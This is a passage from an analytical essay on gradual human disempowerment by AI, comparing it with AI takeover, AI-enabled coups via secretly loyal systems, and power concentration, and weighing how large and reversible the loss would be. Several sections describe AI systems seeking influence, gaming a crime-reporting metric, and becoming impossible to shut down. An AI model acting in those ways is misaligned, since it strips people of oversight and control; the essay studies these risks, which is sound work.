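The two dangers also call for different precautions. Spare power stations, food stocks and paper records would make a collapse less likely or easier to survive, but they would do little to stop a society from drifting out of human control while everything works. Some precautions might even reduce one danger and increase the other. For instance, making automated systems more reliable lowers the risk of a breakdown but gives people more reason to delegate to them.

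*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises both accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption seems less plausible in the perfect storm, since repeated attacks on power grids and an unstable economy would presumably slow AI development. It is more plausible in a drift where the economy keeps growing.

Kasirzadeh cites Ord as an example of the decisive view, quoting his claim that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". A gradual process can have a decisive moment too, although Ord's wording seems to rule this out. There may be a last year in which people could still take back control, even if nobody recognises it at the time and nothing dramatic happens.

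### Power concentration and AI-enabled coups

Power concentration is the hardest of the other dangers to separate from gradual disempowerment, because both begin when powerful people no longer need everyone else. In 2025, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described how a small group could use AI to stage a coup. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI systems could do their work instead.

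Davidson and his co-authors describe three main ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that goes undetected while armies and ministries adopt them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design.

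In each of these cases the AI obeys someone who wants control, whereas in gradual disempowerment everyone may lose control, including the people who appear to be in charge. A dictator could later decide to hold elections again, or might die and leave quarrelling successors. If no person is in charge, there may be nobody who can decide to bring elections back.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment, has pointed out that the slower things change, the harder it is to tell grabbing power from trying to avoid being outcompeted. He asks whether starting a company or a political party is a power grab. Hammer Co.'s competitor might keep buying rivals until it owns half the country's factories, and its owner might sincerely say at every stage that the firm had to grow to survive. The answer to the second question would then depend on when the owner began to want control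 for its own sake, which the owner may not know.

### Would obedient AI be enough?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued in detail that gradual disempowerment might not be a separate existential danger if every AI did what its user wanted. He assumes that developers can make AI obey its users at little extra cost. Under that assumption, he expects at least some people to keep control, because powerful people generally want to stay in power and would have excellent advice on how to do so.

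Before changing how the company is run, the shareholders of an automated mine can ask an AI adviser whether they will still control it in ten years. If the adviser says no, they can vote for a different arrangement. Wanting to protect their own money is enough motivation, so they don't have to cooperate with other companies or care about humanity. They can also let AI make nearly all the mine's decisions, since the important question for Greenblatt is who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

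Greenblatt accepts that some organisations might drift out of their owners' control. He expects other people, with AI advisers, to notice this and respond through the courts or in other ways. Even if a few AI-run companies escaped with their wealth, they would probably have only part of the world's resources.

Greenblatt still thinks that AI systems might disobey people and seize power, that a few people might use obedient AI to rule everyone else, and that new weapons or very rapid industrial growth could kill many people. But these dangers are mostly already known by other names, such as AI takeover, power concentration and misuse. He doubts that the remedies proposed for gradual disempowerment would do much about them.

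Christiano's "strategy-stealing" argument supports this view. If an AI that serves nobody finds a good way to gain influence, people with equally capable AI can usually copy it, so they should keep roughly the share of influence they started with. Christiano allows that they may lose some. Suppose such an AI owns 1 percent of the world's resources and uses all of it to gain long-term influence, while people own the other 99 percent but use only a tenth of it that way. The AI then accounts for about 9 percent of the resources used to gain influence, which is much more than 1 percent but still leaves people with most of the influence.

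Kulveit replies that companies, ministries and other organisations, rather than individuals, mostly build and deploy AI. AI that serves these organisations faithfully may not serve people. Even a chief executive or a prime minister has less freedom than their title suggests, because they keep their position, and the money and status that come with it, by doing what the organisation needs, such as making it grow or protecting it from rivals. An AI adviser to a prime minister might correctly say that the government needs radical reform, then decline to help because its overseers would regard that as destabilising.

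Duvenaud also thinks that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. He gives the example of neighbouring communities in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to make threats they couldn't take back, and the weaker communities might reject a complicated treaty for fear it would eventually leave them powerless. Duvenaud isn't certain which would happen, and says his view depends on whether such problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

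The representatives would probably be unequal as well. A citizen might have one modest AI system while the government ran tens of thousands of better ones, and the government's systems might persuade the citizen's own. Duvenaud compares people in this position to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely try to help them. But other humans care only about their own growth and security, and they become richer because they don't spend time on monkeys. They bid more and more for the forest, or tax it heavily. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and they spend all the money on rent.

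The monkey story shows how loyal representatives could fail, but it assumes a city that already contains many humans who work for no monkey. The equivalent would be a world full of AI systems or organisations that serve no person, and Greenblatt thinks people would guard their own interests too carefully to let that happen on a large scale. If the government's AI outargues everyone else's, but the people running the government still control it, the result is power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment.

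### What the disagreement depends on

Part of the disagreement is about whether keeping humans in control creates a one-off disadvantage or a continuing one. A simple model from the same debate has two teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that the people must stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the first one wins, and its people may no longer be in control. Greenblatt asks why only one team should survive, and whether the second team would keep falling behind or just start a little late.

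In the previous section's example, a lasting difference in returns cut the slower group of investors' share of wealth from half to about 6.5 percent in 20 years. A one-time cost would have a much smaller effect. If keeping people in charge cost that group 10 percent of its wealth once, and both groups then grew at the same rate, its share would fall to about 47 percent and stay there. A safety test that developers carry out once per system might have a one-time cost like this. A rule that a person must approve every decision would have a continuing cost, which could increase as AI became faster.

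The other part is whether people would act on good advice. Greenblatt's shareholders can protect themselves with a vote, so self-interest may be enough for them. Stopping an arms race or a competition to remove human oversight requires many parties to agree, and some may refuse even if they know the likely result. Governments have had detailed scientific advice on climate change for decades but have done less than it recommends. But AI might make agreements easier, for instance by finding compromises that human negotiators miss or checking whether each side keeps its promises.

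Greenblatt's objection is strongest against the claim that every human would lose control, and does much less to show that most people would keep any. He considers it quite plausible that a small group would end up with far more power than everyone else, and he doesn't claim his argument is airtight. Gradual disempowerment is therefore clearly distinct from takeover and misuse only if even the owners and rulers lose control while their AI systems still obey them. Kulveit and Duvenaud have explained how that could happen, but they have not yet given a detailed, convincing scenario. If developers cannot make AI reliably obedient, the objection's main assumption is false, but much of the danger may then be ordinary AI takeover.

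### Christiano's case crosses the line

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes both kinds of danger, and the first half raises a problem for the first question. A police AI told to reduce reported crime might do so by making crimes harder to report. By the definition of alignment used here, it is misaligned because it hasn't done what people wanted, even though it followed its instructions. The other three answers are also no, since nobody intends the harm, nothing seizes power, and a replacement trained on the same figures would probably behave the same way.

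This makes the first half similar but not identical to gradual disempowerment. In Christiano's version, people lose influence because they cannot tell AI what they really want. In Kulveit and Duvenaud's, they could lose it even if each AI understood its user perfectly. Greenblatt thinks this difference is important. Better AI training might solve Christiano's problem but would not stop one hammer maker from undercutting another.

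In the second half of the post, some AI systems seek influence and gain it by being useful. Christiano expected the final failure to come at a vulnerable time, such as during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems malfunction, which puts others into situations they weren't trained for, and those malfunction too. People then discover that they can't shut the systems down or manage without them. This ending could be very sudden, although some writers cite the post as an argument against sudden disempowerment. Christiano mainly doubted that a powerful AI would take its creators by surprise while the rest of the world was still much as it is now.

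The answers are therefore different for the second half. Some AI systems act against the wishes of the people they serve, and there may be a recognisable moment when people lose control. Removing those systems early would help, but hospitals, banks and armies may depend on them by the time anyone sees the need. The second half also resembles Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, because a shock causes a collapse after a long period of growing weakness.

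Someone who applied the four questions a year before the shock might answer no to all four and conclude that people were merely delegating too much. If they applied the questions again a week after the shock, they would call the same process an AI takeover.

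## Judging how much would be lost

We can know how people would lose control without knowing how bad the loss would be. Two populations might have equally little say over their future, while one has good hospitals and long holidays and the other cannot afford bread. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose basic freedoms or the means to meet their basic needs. They describe both kinds in the economy, culture and the state.

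| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or public payments, while almost all activity serves AI operations. | Land, energy and raw materials cost more than people can pay, and some necessities disappear from the market. |
| Culture | Human artists keep working in a niche, and AI companions, advisers and therapists take over many human roles. | AI systems spread ideologies that harm people, or produce a culture that people cannot follow at all. |
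| State | Services improve and elections continue, but votes and protests change very little. | The state looks after its own survival and removes people from decisions because they are slow or a security risk. |

A country can be in different columns for different systems. Its citizens might be rich but live under a government that watches them constantly and ignores what they say. Kulveit and colleagues compare people at the absolute end to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter from systems they neither understand nor influence. By this comparison, even well-fed people can count as absolutely disempowered if they have lost their basic freedoms. The prosperous but powerless population is better off because its members still choose their friends, homes and hobbies, though they have no real say in how the world around them works.

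### Is comfort without control an enormous loss?

Kulveit and colleagues call even relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential", because humanity could no longer direct economic resources to ends it had chosen. Their scenario includes a second loss, because the AI-run economy spends nearly everything on huge computing facilities and on calculations that serve no human purpose.

Suppose AI systems spent the same resources on curing diseases, restoring forests and exploring space, much as people would have done. People would lose just as much control, but far less of what they wanted. If the resources were wasted instead, the loss would be enormous even for someone who cares only about welfare, because those resources could have supported a vast number of good lives. The claim is therefore strong if the AI economy is wasteful, but if it is well run, the claim depends on how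 much control matters in itself.

The wasteful version could happen without making anyone poor. Tom Davidson describes a world in which people can compete only by using AI systems that return a little value to them and divert more than 99 percent to the AI systems' own goals. Nobody in this world expects to die, so few people have a strong selfish reason to stop it. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but unlikely. It also requires AI systems that are somewhat misaligned, although they never try to seize power.

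Kulveit and colleagues are more cautious about culture. They write that a world in which AI makes most of the films, books and news, and keeps many people company, is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They worry that people would be less able to resist harmful ideologies and addictive entertainment. This is an argument for control as a safeguard, and it would be much weaker if something else protected people equally well.

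How much would be lost also depends on how much control humanity has now. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine our future. By that standard, humanity's control is fairly weak. According to the paper, humanity has no central authority or explicit objectives, and its "goals" emerge from the interaction of billions of people and countless institutions. For example, nobody decided that cities should be rebuilt around the car in the twentieth century, though some cities have since given streets back to pedestrians. It is easier to see that the loss would be enormous if we compare the powerless future with one in which people learned to direct their future better than they do today.

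### From poverty to extinction

Absolute disempowerment could go further. Kulveit and colleagues think it could plausibly lead to human extinction or something similar, because human flourishing takes substantial resources in global terms. Spelled out, the argument has roughly five steps:

1. People lose their wages, and other income does not make up the difference.
2. AI-run businesses earn more from land, energy and raw materials than people can, so they outbid them.
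3. Companies stop maintaining the supply chains that people need, because these customers no longer pay enough.
4. Governments, owners and AI systems fail to help.
5. The same thing happens everywhere and continues until nobody is left.

The third step could affect people who still have some money. A fertiliser plant, for example, has high fixed costs, so it might close after half its customers stopped paying, and the other half would lose their supply too. Kulveit and colleagues expect the goods that take the most resources to become more expensive first, and some necessities to become unavailable later.

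The fourth and fifth steps are much harder to defend. Keeping everyone alive might cost only a tiny part of an economy far more productive than today's. If people still owned 1 percent of that economy, or if the AI systems running it cared about them even slightly, that might be enough to feed them all. Extinction through high prices therefore requires property, public support and charity to fail almost completely. Subsistence farmers, who buy little, would also have to lose their land. That could happen if people became too weak to defend their property, but it does not follow from high prices alone.

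Pollution or resource depletion could also kill people without pricing them out of anything, as in Critch's production web. Savings would not protect people if the air became unbreathable. But this requires factories that people can no longer regulate and that can keep running in conditions that kill humans.

Being priced out could therefore lead to extinction, but not necessarily. A small, poor human population might survive at the edges of an AI economy, as other apes do at the edges of ours. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees have very little power compared with humans, even though no single person or institution rules the world. People in the chimpanzees' position could lose nearly everything their future might have held, even if some of them survived.

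### Control as part of a good life

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that losing control would matter even if people were perfectly happy, because no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. Krook imagines an advanced AI that acts in humanity's best interests and places everyone under something like a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian decides for a person who cannot. People could insist on deciding for themselves, but they would get worse results. Over time, deciding anything would seem irrational, and people would lose the skill of making decisions.

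Krook supports this with the example of the "happy slave". Slaveholders in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were happy and did not need freedom. Krook replies that nobody in captivity can be truly happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy.

This answers the slaveholders well, but it supports Krook's conclusion less than it seems to. If captives are never truly happy, slavery damages their welfare, and someone who cares only about welfare would condemn it too. Showing that control matters in itself requires an example of people who are truly happy but still lack something important. Slavery also involved violence and forced labour, which the prosperous but powerless population does not suffer.

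Many of Krook's examples concern personal choices, such as what to eat, whom to date and which job to take. People could keep making all of these choices themselves and still have no influence over their government, or they could leave some of them to an AI and still be able to vote the government out.

The political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom fits the collective loss better. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, so you are unfree if someone can interfere arbitrarily in your life, even if they never do. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this idea to a perfectly benevolent, superintelligent governor, which would still dominate its citizens if they had no effective way to contest its decisions. Pettit requires citizens to share control of the state equally, which is difficult if its ruler is vastly more capable than any of them.

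Imagine two pensioners who receive the same payment every month. The first is free in Pettit's sense because they can take the pension office to court or help vote out the minister in charge. The second is not, because they depend on an AI system that nobody can overrule, even though it has always paid generously.

The citizens of the outcompeted state may be in a similar position if a stronger neighbour could dictate their laws but hasn't yet done so. Their loss matters less to humanity as a whole because people elsewhere still govern themselves, but it can matter a great deal to them. Many colonised peoples, for example, demanded independence without first showing that it would make them richer.

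Pettit's account gives good reason to think that comfortable people could lack something important, but much less reason to think they would lack most of what makes a future good. For much of history, people lived under rulers they could not remove, and it would be strange to conclude that their lives had almost no value. Kulveit and colleagues note that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or even incomprehensible. Those cultures may have been mistaken, but the disagreement is a reason not to let freedom outweigh everything else.

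### If only welfare counts

Someone who cares only about welfare will judge the prosperous but powerless population by how well its members live. If AI systems keep them healthy, safe and happy, this person will not count their loss of control as bad in itself.

The argument for letting a superintelligent AI govern is a new version of an old argument for rule by the wise. The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised such "guardianship" partly because no human ruler could know enough to deserve that power. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* notes that a superintelligent AI might appear to meet this requirement. The philosopher Jason Brennan has argued for restricting political participation because many voters are incompetent, and every voter might look incompetent next to a superintelligent AI.

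Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a large improvement. People are often selfish, closed-minded and bad at their jobs. AI systems could be better in all these ways, and might leave people with more effective control over their circumstances than they have now. Davidson therefore warns that refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake, and compares leaving them to humans in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

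The comparison with a child also suggests a limit, since parents normally expect to give up their authority when the child grows up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. Hammer Co.'s owner could leave the books to the same accountant for thirty years and still be free to hire another. Davidson's argument strongly supports delegating in this way, but it is weaker support for giving up control permanently, because people might later discover that the AI had misunderstood them or that they had wanted the wrong things.

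A possible compromise is to treat an AI government as a trustee that must use its power for the people it serves, an approach philosophers call fiduciary theory. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* considers it the most promising framework for a limited AI role in government. But people would have to be able to supervise and dismiss the trustee, which would become harder as the AI became more capable.

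### Worthy successors and empty ones

A future might also be good because of what happens to minds other than ours. 80,000 Hours suggests that humanity may one day be glad to hand the future to AI systems it considers worthy descendants. Carlsmith agrees that we may eventually have good reason to share power with AI, especially if it is conscious and cooperative. He doesn't claim that humans have a deep right to rule over the systems they build. But he wants people to make this choice deliberately, once they understand what is at stake.

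Competition is a poor way to make that choice. The owner of Hammer Co. buys robots to keep the firm's customers, without considering whether the robots would make good heirs to human civilisation. An accidental handover might still go well, but only by luck. Mowshowitz is pessimistic even about deliberate handovers, because he has seen no proposal that he expects to preserve much of value.

AI successors might not be conscious. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2014 book in which Bostrom discussed a civilisation that keeps growing while competition removes consciousness from it. He called the result a "Disneyland with no children". If feelings add nothing to a system's productivity, or make it slower or more expensive to run, businesses that use unfeeling systems will tend to grow faster.

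This assumes that consciousness can be separated from the abilities that make AI useful, and nobody knows whether it can. We might also fail to notice if consciousness were missing, because AI systems learn from human writing and could describe joy convincingly whether or not they felt any. Carlsmith admits that people have very little idea how to tell which artificial systems deserve moral concern.

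Even if the successors were conscious, their future would not necessarily be good. 80,000 Hours also worries that fierce Darwinian competition between digital agents could leave them little time for anything except surviving. If they suffered, this outcome might be worse than having successors that weren't conscious.

### Does Carlsmith's 95 percent carry over?

Carlsmith divides the argument that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe into six premises. The last is that the permanent and unintentional disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Because this is a separate premise, someone can accept that AI will disempower humanity and still deny that this would be one. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of 95 percent if the other five were true, and said he hadn't thought about it very much. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026)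 restates the argument and also keeps this premise separate, as "Catastrophe".

Carlsmith considers a few reasons to deny it. One is that sufficiently intelligent minds might all come to want the same things, perhaps because those things are objectively right. He finds this unconvincing. If you program an AI to lose at chess, making it more intelligent should make it better at losing, and there is no reason to think it will start trying to win. He takes more seriously the possibility that cooperation or self-modification would push different minds towards similar goals. The AI systems might also be conscious, enjoy their lives or share some human values.

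The 95 percent doesn't directly apply to gradual disempowerment, because it is conditional on the other premises being true. That means AI systems have already sought power in ways nobody intended, done more than a trillion dollars of damage and gone on to disempower nearly everyone. Such behaviour is strong evidence that they have goals people don't share. Carlsmith also says his overall estimate leaves out cases that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking.

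If every AI still follows instructions, we have less evidence that AI goals are alien to ours. The prosperous but powerless population has also kept its comfort, which has some value. But obedient AI could still waste the future by serving companies that pursued only growth. A probability somewhat below Carlsmith's 95 percent seems reasonable for this population, though there is no good method for choosing the number. For the population priced out of necessities, the probability should probably be closer to 95 percent, because that economy has clearly stopped meeting people's needs.

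### Compared with what?

People could also keep control and still waste most of their future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes surviving (avoiding catastrophes such as extinction) from flourishing (having a good future afterwards). He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 percent, but expects that if it does, it will achieve less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future.

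Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100 points, the chance of survival is 80 percent, and each surviving future is worth 10 points. Preventing every catastrophe would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points, adding 2 points of expected value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 90 points with a probability of 80 percent, or 72 points of expected value, which is 36 times as much.

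Surviving futures could have such low value because a single flaw may remove much of a future's value. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living among restored nature, and argue that even this could fall far short of the best future. They suggest that a future's value may behave like the product of many factors. If ten factors each reach 90 percent of their best level, the future has only about 35 percent of the best possible value. They point to factory farming as a flaw in today's world that may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. In a rich AI-run society, the flaw might be the lack of self-government or something nobody had noticed.

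MacAskill counts permanent disempowerment among the catastrophes that humanity has to avoid, and treats a future in which it happens as worth roughly nothing. This is easier to accept if the disempowered population can't afford necessities than if it is prosperous. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it. The series also leaves open whether a great future has to come about through a just process, so it does not settle how valuable self-government is.

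Disempowerment seems less bad if we expect little from human rule. If a future with humans in charge would be worth 10 and one where they are powerless would be worth 8, disempowerment destroys only a fifth of the expected value. If wise AI systems would achieve a future worth 30, disempowerment is an improvement. But somebody has to notice and correct a society's flaws. MacAskill hopes for a "viatopia", a society that can guide itself towards near-best outcomes and keeps many possible futures open. People without power could not do the guiding, so the outcome would depend on AI systems doing it for them.

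### One future, two scores

Moorhouse and MacAskill define the numbers in such arguments by comparing futures with gambles. On their scale, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 100. A future scores 50 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between those two outcomes, and 15 if it is exactly as good as a 15 percent chance of the best future and an 85 percent chance of extinction.

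Suppose two people agree on every fact about the prosperous but powerless population, including that its situation is permanent. They also agree that humanity's future had an expected value of 60 before the loss (all figures here are invented). One thinks only welfare counts and values the powerless future at 50. The other thinks losing self-government destroys 70 percent of the value of an otherwise good future, and so values it at 15. The table adds two more views, one between theirs and one that gives self-government even more weight, and applies Greaves's two thresholds, a loss of 50 or 90 percent of expected value.

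| Value destroyed by losing self-government | Score of the powerless future | Loss from 60 | More than 50% lost? | More than 90% lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 17% | No | No |
| 40% | 30 | 50% | Borderline | No |
| 70% | 15 | 75% | Yes | No |
| 88% | 6 | 90% | Yes | Borderline |

With the 50 percent threshold, the two people reach opposite verdicts, and further research into AI would not settle their disagreement. With the 90 percent threshold, both answer no. To call this future an existential catastrophe at that threshold, a person would have to believe that self-government accounts for almost nine-tenths of a good future's value, which few people would accept on reflection.

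Someone who finds both views equally plausible might average the scores to get 32.5. The loss would then be 46 percent, just below the lower threshold. Philosophers disagree, however, about whether it makes sense to average moral views.

The facts still matter because they determine the welfare score. If the AI systems wasted more of the world's resources and that score fell from 50 to 35, self-government would need to account for only about 14 percent of the future's value for the loss to reach one half.

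The future in which the population is priced out of necessities scores very low on human welfare and self-government, so most of the disagreement is about the AI systems that succeed it. Suppose this future is worth 40 if those systems are conscious and living well, and nothing otherwise. Someone who values all minds equally and thinks the two possibilities equally likely would score it at 20, a loss of two-thirds from a baseline of 60. They would have to be at least 75 percent confident that the systems are conscious and living well to bring the loss down to one half. Someone who cares only about human beings can score this future close to zero without knowing anything about machine consciousness.

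## Judging whether the loss could be stopped or reversed

The scores for the two populations are based on the assumption that people never regain control. If they regain it after a century, nearly all of humanity's future may remain. Suppose humanity could last another million years and every year has equal value. A century without control would then remove one ten-thousandth of the total value. That loss would be terrible for the people who live through it, but it would be far below Greaves's lower threshold of one half.

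### What the arithmetic requires

Even a small chance of recovery makes the loss temporary if the chance stays the same every year. If people have a 1 percent chance of regaining control each year, the probability that they are still powerless after n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 percent after 100 years and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 years.

The result is very different if the chance itself shrinks. Suppose it starts at 1 percent and falls by 2 percent each year, to 0.98 percent in the second year, about 0.96 percent in the third and so on. However long people wait, these yearly chances never add up to more than 50 percent. The probability that people never regain control is:

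(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.01 × 0.98) × (1 − 0.01 × 0.98²) × … ≈ 0.61

The table compares several cases. All the figures are invented, since nobody knows the real chance.

| Yearly chance of recovery | Still powerless after 100 years | Still powerless after 1,000 years | Powerless for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| Stays at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by 1% each year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
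| Starts at 1%, falls by 2% each year | 65% | 61% | 61% |
| Starts at 1%, falls by 5% each year | 82% | 82% | 82% |

If the chance of recovery stayed at one in a thousand each year, the loss would eventually end, though that might take many centuries. Anyone who claims the loss would be permanent therefore has to explain why recovery would keep getting harder, not just why it would be hard.

If the yearly chance of recovery shrinks over time, recovery is most likely to come in the early years. When that chance falls by 2 percent a year, the first 34 years account for about half of the sum of the yearly chances. People who are still powerless after a century have only about a 6 percent chance of ever recovering.

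Our uncertainty about the yearly chance also matters. If we think it is equally likely to be 1 percent or zero, we should put the probability of a permanent loss at 50 percent.

### Why recovery might keep getting harder

Strikes lose their force once employers can replace the strikers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments also rely on most people obeying voluntarily, even to keep order and collect taxes. If automated police and tax systems can manage without that cooperation, people can no longer put pressure on a government by refusing to cooperate. Recovery would be much harder once strikes and revolts had lost their force, but the chance of it might then stay at the same low level rather than keep falling, as in the table's second row.

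The loss of skills may level off too. After two generations, perhaps nobody alive would have run a pension office without AI. Relearning the work would take time, and pensions might arrive late for years. But people could use old records, and AI might teach them very well.

Dependence on AI could keep deepening over time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people may come to need AI to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. Officials who want to check an AI's decisions may need more AI to do it. Each new system is also built to work with the existing ones, so replacing any one of them with people becomes harder.

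*Why do we need social singularity?* gives the similar example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway track and shaped the whole industry from then on. A company that later preferred another width would have cut itself off from its neighbours. But this kind of lock-in can end if everyone moves together. In 1886, railways in the American South agreed on a date and changed the width of thousands of miles of track in about two days.

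People would find it harder to agree on such a date if powerful institutions opposed it. Automated companies could lobby against laws that gave work back to people, and a government that had removed people from its decisions would have little reason to let them back in. Even an obedient AI that officials had told to keep paying pensions might correctly advise against handing the job to inexperienced humans.

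Such institutions could also last much longer than human ones. Governments change partly because leaders die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that advanced AI systems need not age, and that people could copy or reset them if their goals drifted. Assadi presents this as a way for a civilisation to preserve values it has chosen, but it would preserve goals nobody chose just as well.

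Competition is the best reason to expect the chance of stopping or reversing the loss to keep shrinking. A country that returns work to people will produce less than its rivals, and the gap will grow as AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues also expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a restriction sacrifices, the more people gain by evading it. A rule that cost a country 5 percent of its output this year might cost it half its output in twenty years. The cost would stop rising if AI stopped improving, and it would matter much less if all the major countries returned work to people together.

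The prosperous population would have money, votes and time to organise, but it may not want to risk its comfort. The population priced out of necessities would have strong reasons to act but very few means, and it could not recover if it died out.

History is a poor guide here because the losers could usually hope for help from outside. Poland, for example, regained its independence after the three empires that had divided it collapsed in the First World War. A state outcompeted by AI adopters could hope for something similar. If people lose control in every country, there will be no outside power to help them, though AI-run institutions might still fail on their own.

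### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process down. He also thinks they treat the public almost as onlookers.

Jedlička gives several examples of people who resisted new technology. In 1811 and 1812, the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed the machines that threatened their trade. From 1830, rioters in the English countryside destroyed threshing machines. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He thinks later movements could be stronger, because many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may organise well. He imagines "anti-AI radicals" in conflict with "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and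 fortunes depend on the industry.

Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese government tightly controls its economy, so neither is likely to adopt AI in quite the same way as the United States.

If enough people believe a prediction that AI is about to transform society, they may act early enough to prevent it from coming true. Jedlička calls a large break from the predicted course a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a supposed point at which AI progress becomes explosive. A social singularity could come first and prevent the technological one.

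The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss whether the economy, the state and culture could keep one another in check, and they say people can still intervene. But they say little about strikes, riots and political movements, which have accompanied most large changes in how people work.

Their best reply is that resistance could come too late. The Luddites failed to stop the new machines even though mill owners still needed workers. A movement that began after employers and armies could manage without people would have much less to bargain with. The best time to resist is therefore early, but wages may still be rising then, and most people may see little reason to resist. Differences between countries help only if the slower adopters survive, because they could then preserve human skills and show that another way of living works. If they are outcompeted too, they will only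 have delayed the loss for everyone else.

Jedlička concedes two points that support this reply. Rulers who suppress a revolt may strengthen the existing order, sometimes permanently, and events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any unrest began. But he also points out that revolutions regularly surprise even their participants. A quiet population could be much closer to revolt than it looks, so its quiet doesn't show that the yearly chance of recovery is near zero.

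His critique gives a good reason to think that disempowerment is less likely to happen. It is less useful for judging whether people could reverse it once they had lost both their bargaining power and the means to revolt.

### Could people deal with problems as they appear?

Davidson thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait because the process is slow. People could study it while it was happening and use powerful AI to help them respond. By contrast, they may notice a coup or an AI takeover only when it is too late, and whoever is behind it will fight efforts to stop it. If gradual disempowerment threatened everyone, even presidents and chief executives would have strong reasons to stop it.

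Some problems seem suited to this approach. To replace lost wages, for instance, Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI businesses, give everyone a share of the money, and require people to invest it and spend only the returns. Each person would then have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year. A government could introduce this scheme when wages began to fall, provided it still answered to its voters.

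People have to recognise the problem while they can still do something about it. They will notice if they can't afford food, but they may overlook a loss of influence while daily life is improving. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for the population priced out of necessities than for the prosperous but powerless one.

Better measurements would help. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much of national income goes to AI, separately from labour and capital, and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They would also measure how much money AI spends without supervision and how complex new laws are, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. A government could decide in advance to act if one of these measures reached a certain level. If it waits for obvious harm, it may miss the years when acting would be easiest.

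The chance of recovery could also rise before it falls, an advantage of waiting that the table leaves out. AI might find better policies or help hostile governments reach an agreement. Whether this help outweighs the loss of bargaining power depends on how soon it arrives and whether people can trust it.

### Choosing the future instead of competing for it

Even people who see the problem in time may be unable to act alone. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or became farmers themselves. Nobody in the Stone Age could have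 made this choice for humanity as a whole.

Assadi identifies three conditions, any one of which could in principle let people choose instead:

- **World government.** A single authority bans practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want.
- **Strong coordination.** Many independent powers agree to hold back, and keep to the agreement.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** Each group can defend itself so easily that it can afford to ignore its competitors.

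A world government could make every competitor hold back at once, so none would lose ground by doing so. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom similarly argued that if unchecked evolution leads somewhere bad by default, people can avoid a long-term existential disaster only by creating a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top. A singleton need not be a world government.

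A single power is a dangerous remedy because it could cause a permanent loss of its own. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who warned that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone and its rulers would see no evidence of a better way to live. Even a good world government would have to last, since competition could begin again as soon as it broke up.

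Coordination without a government can work on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They limited the number of licences and enforced the rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated successfully to limit chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

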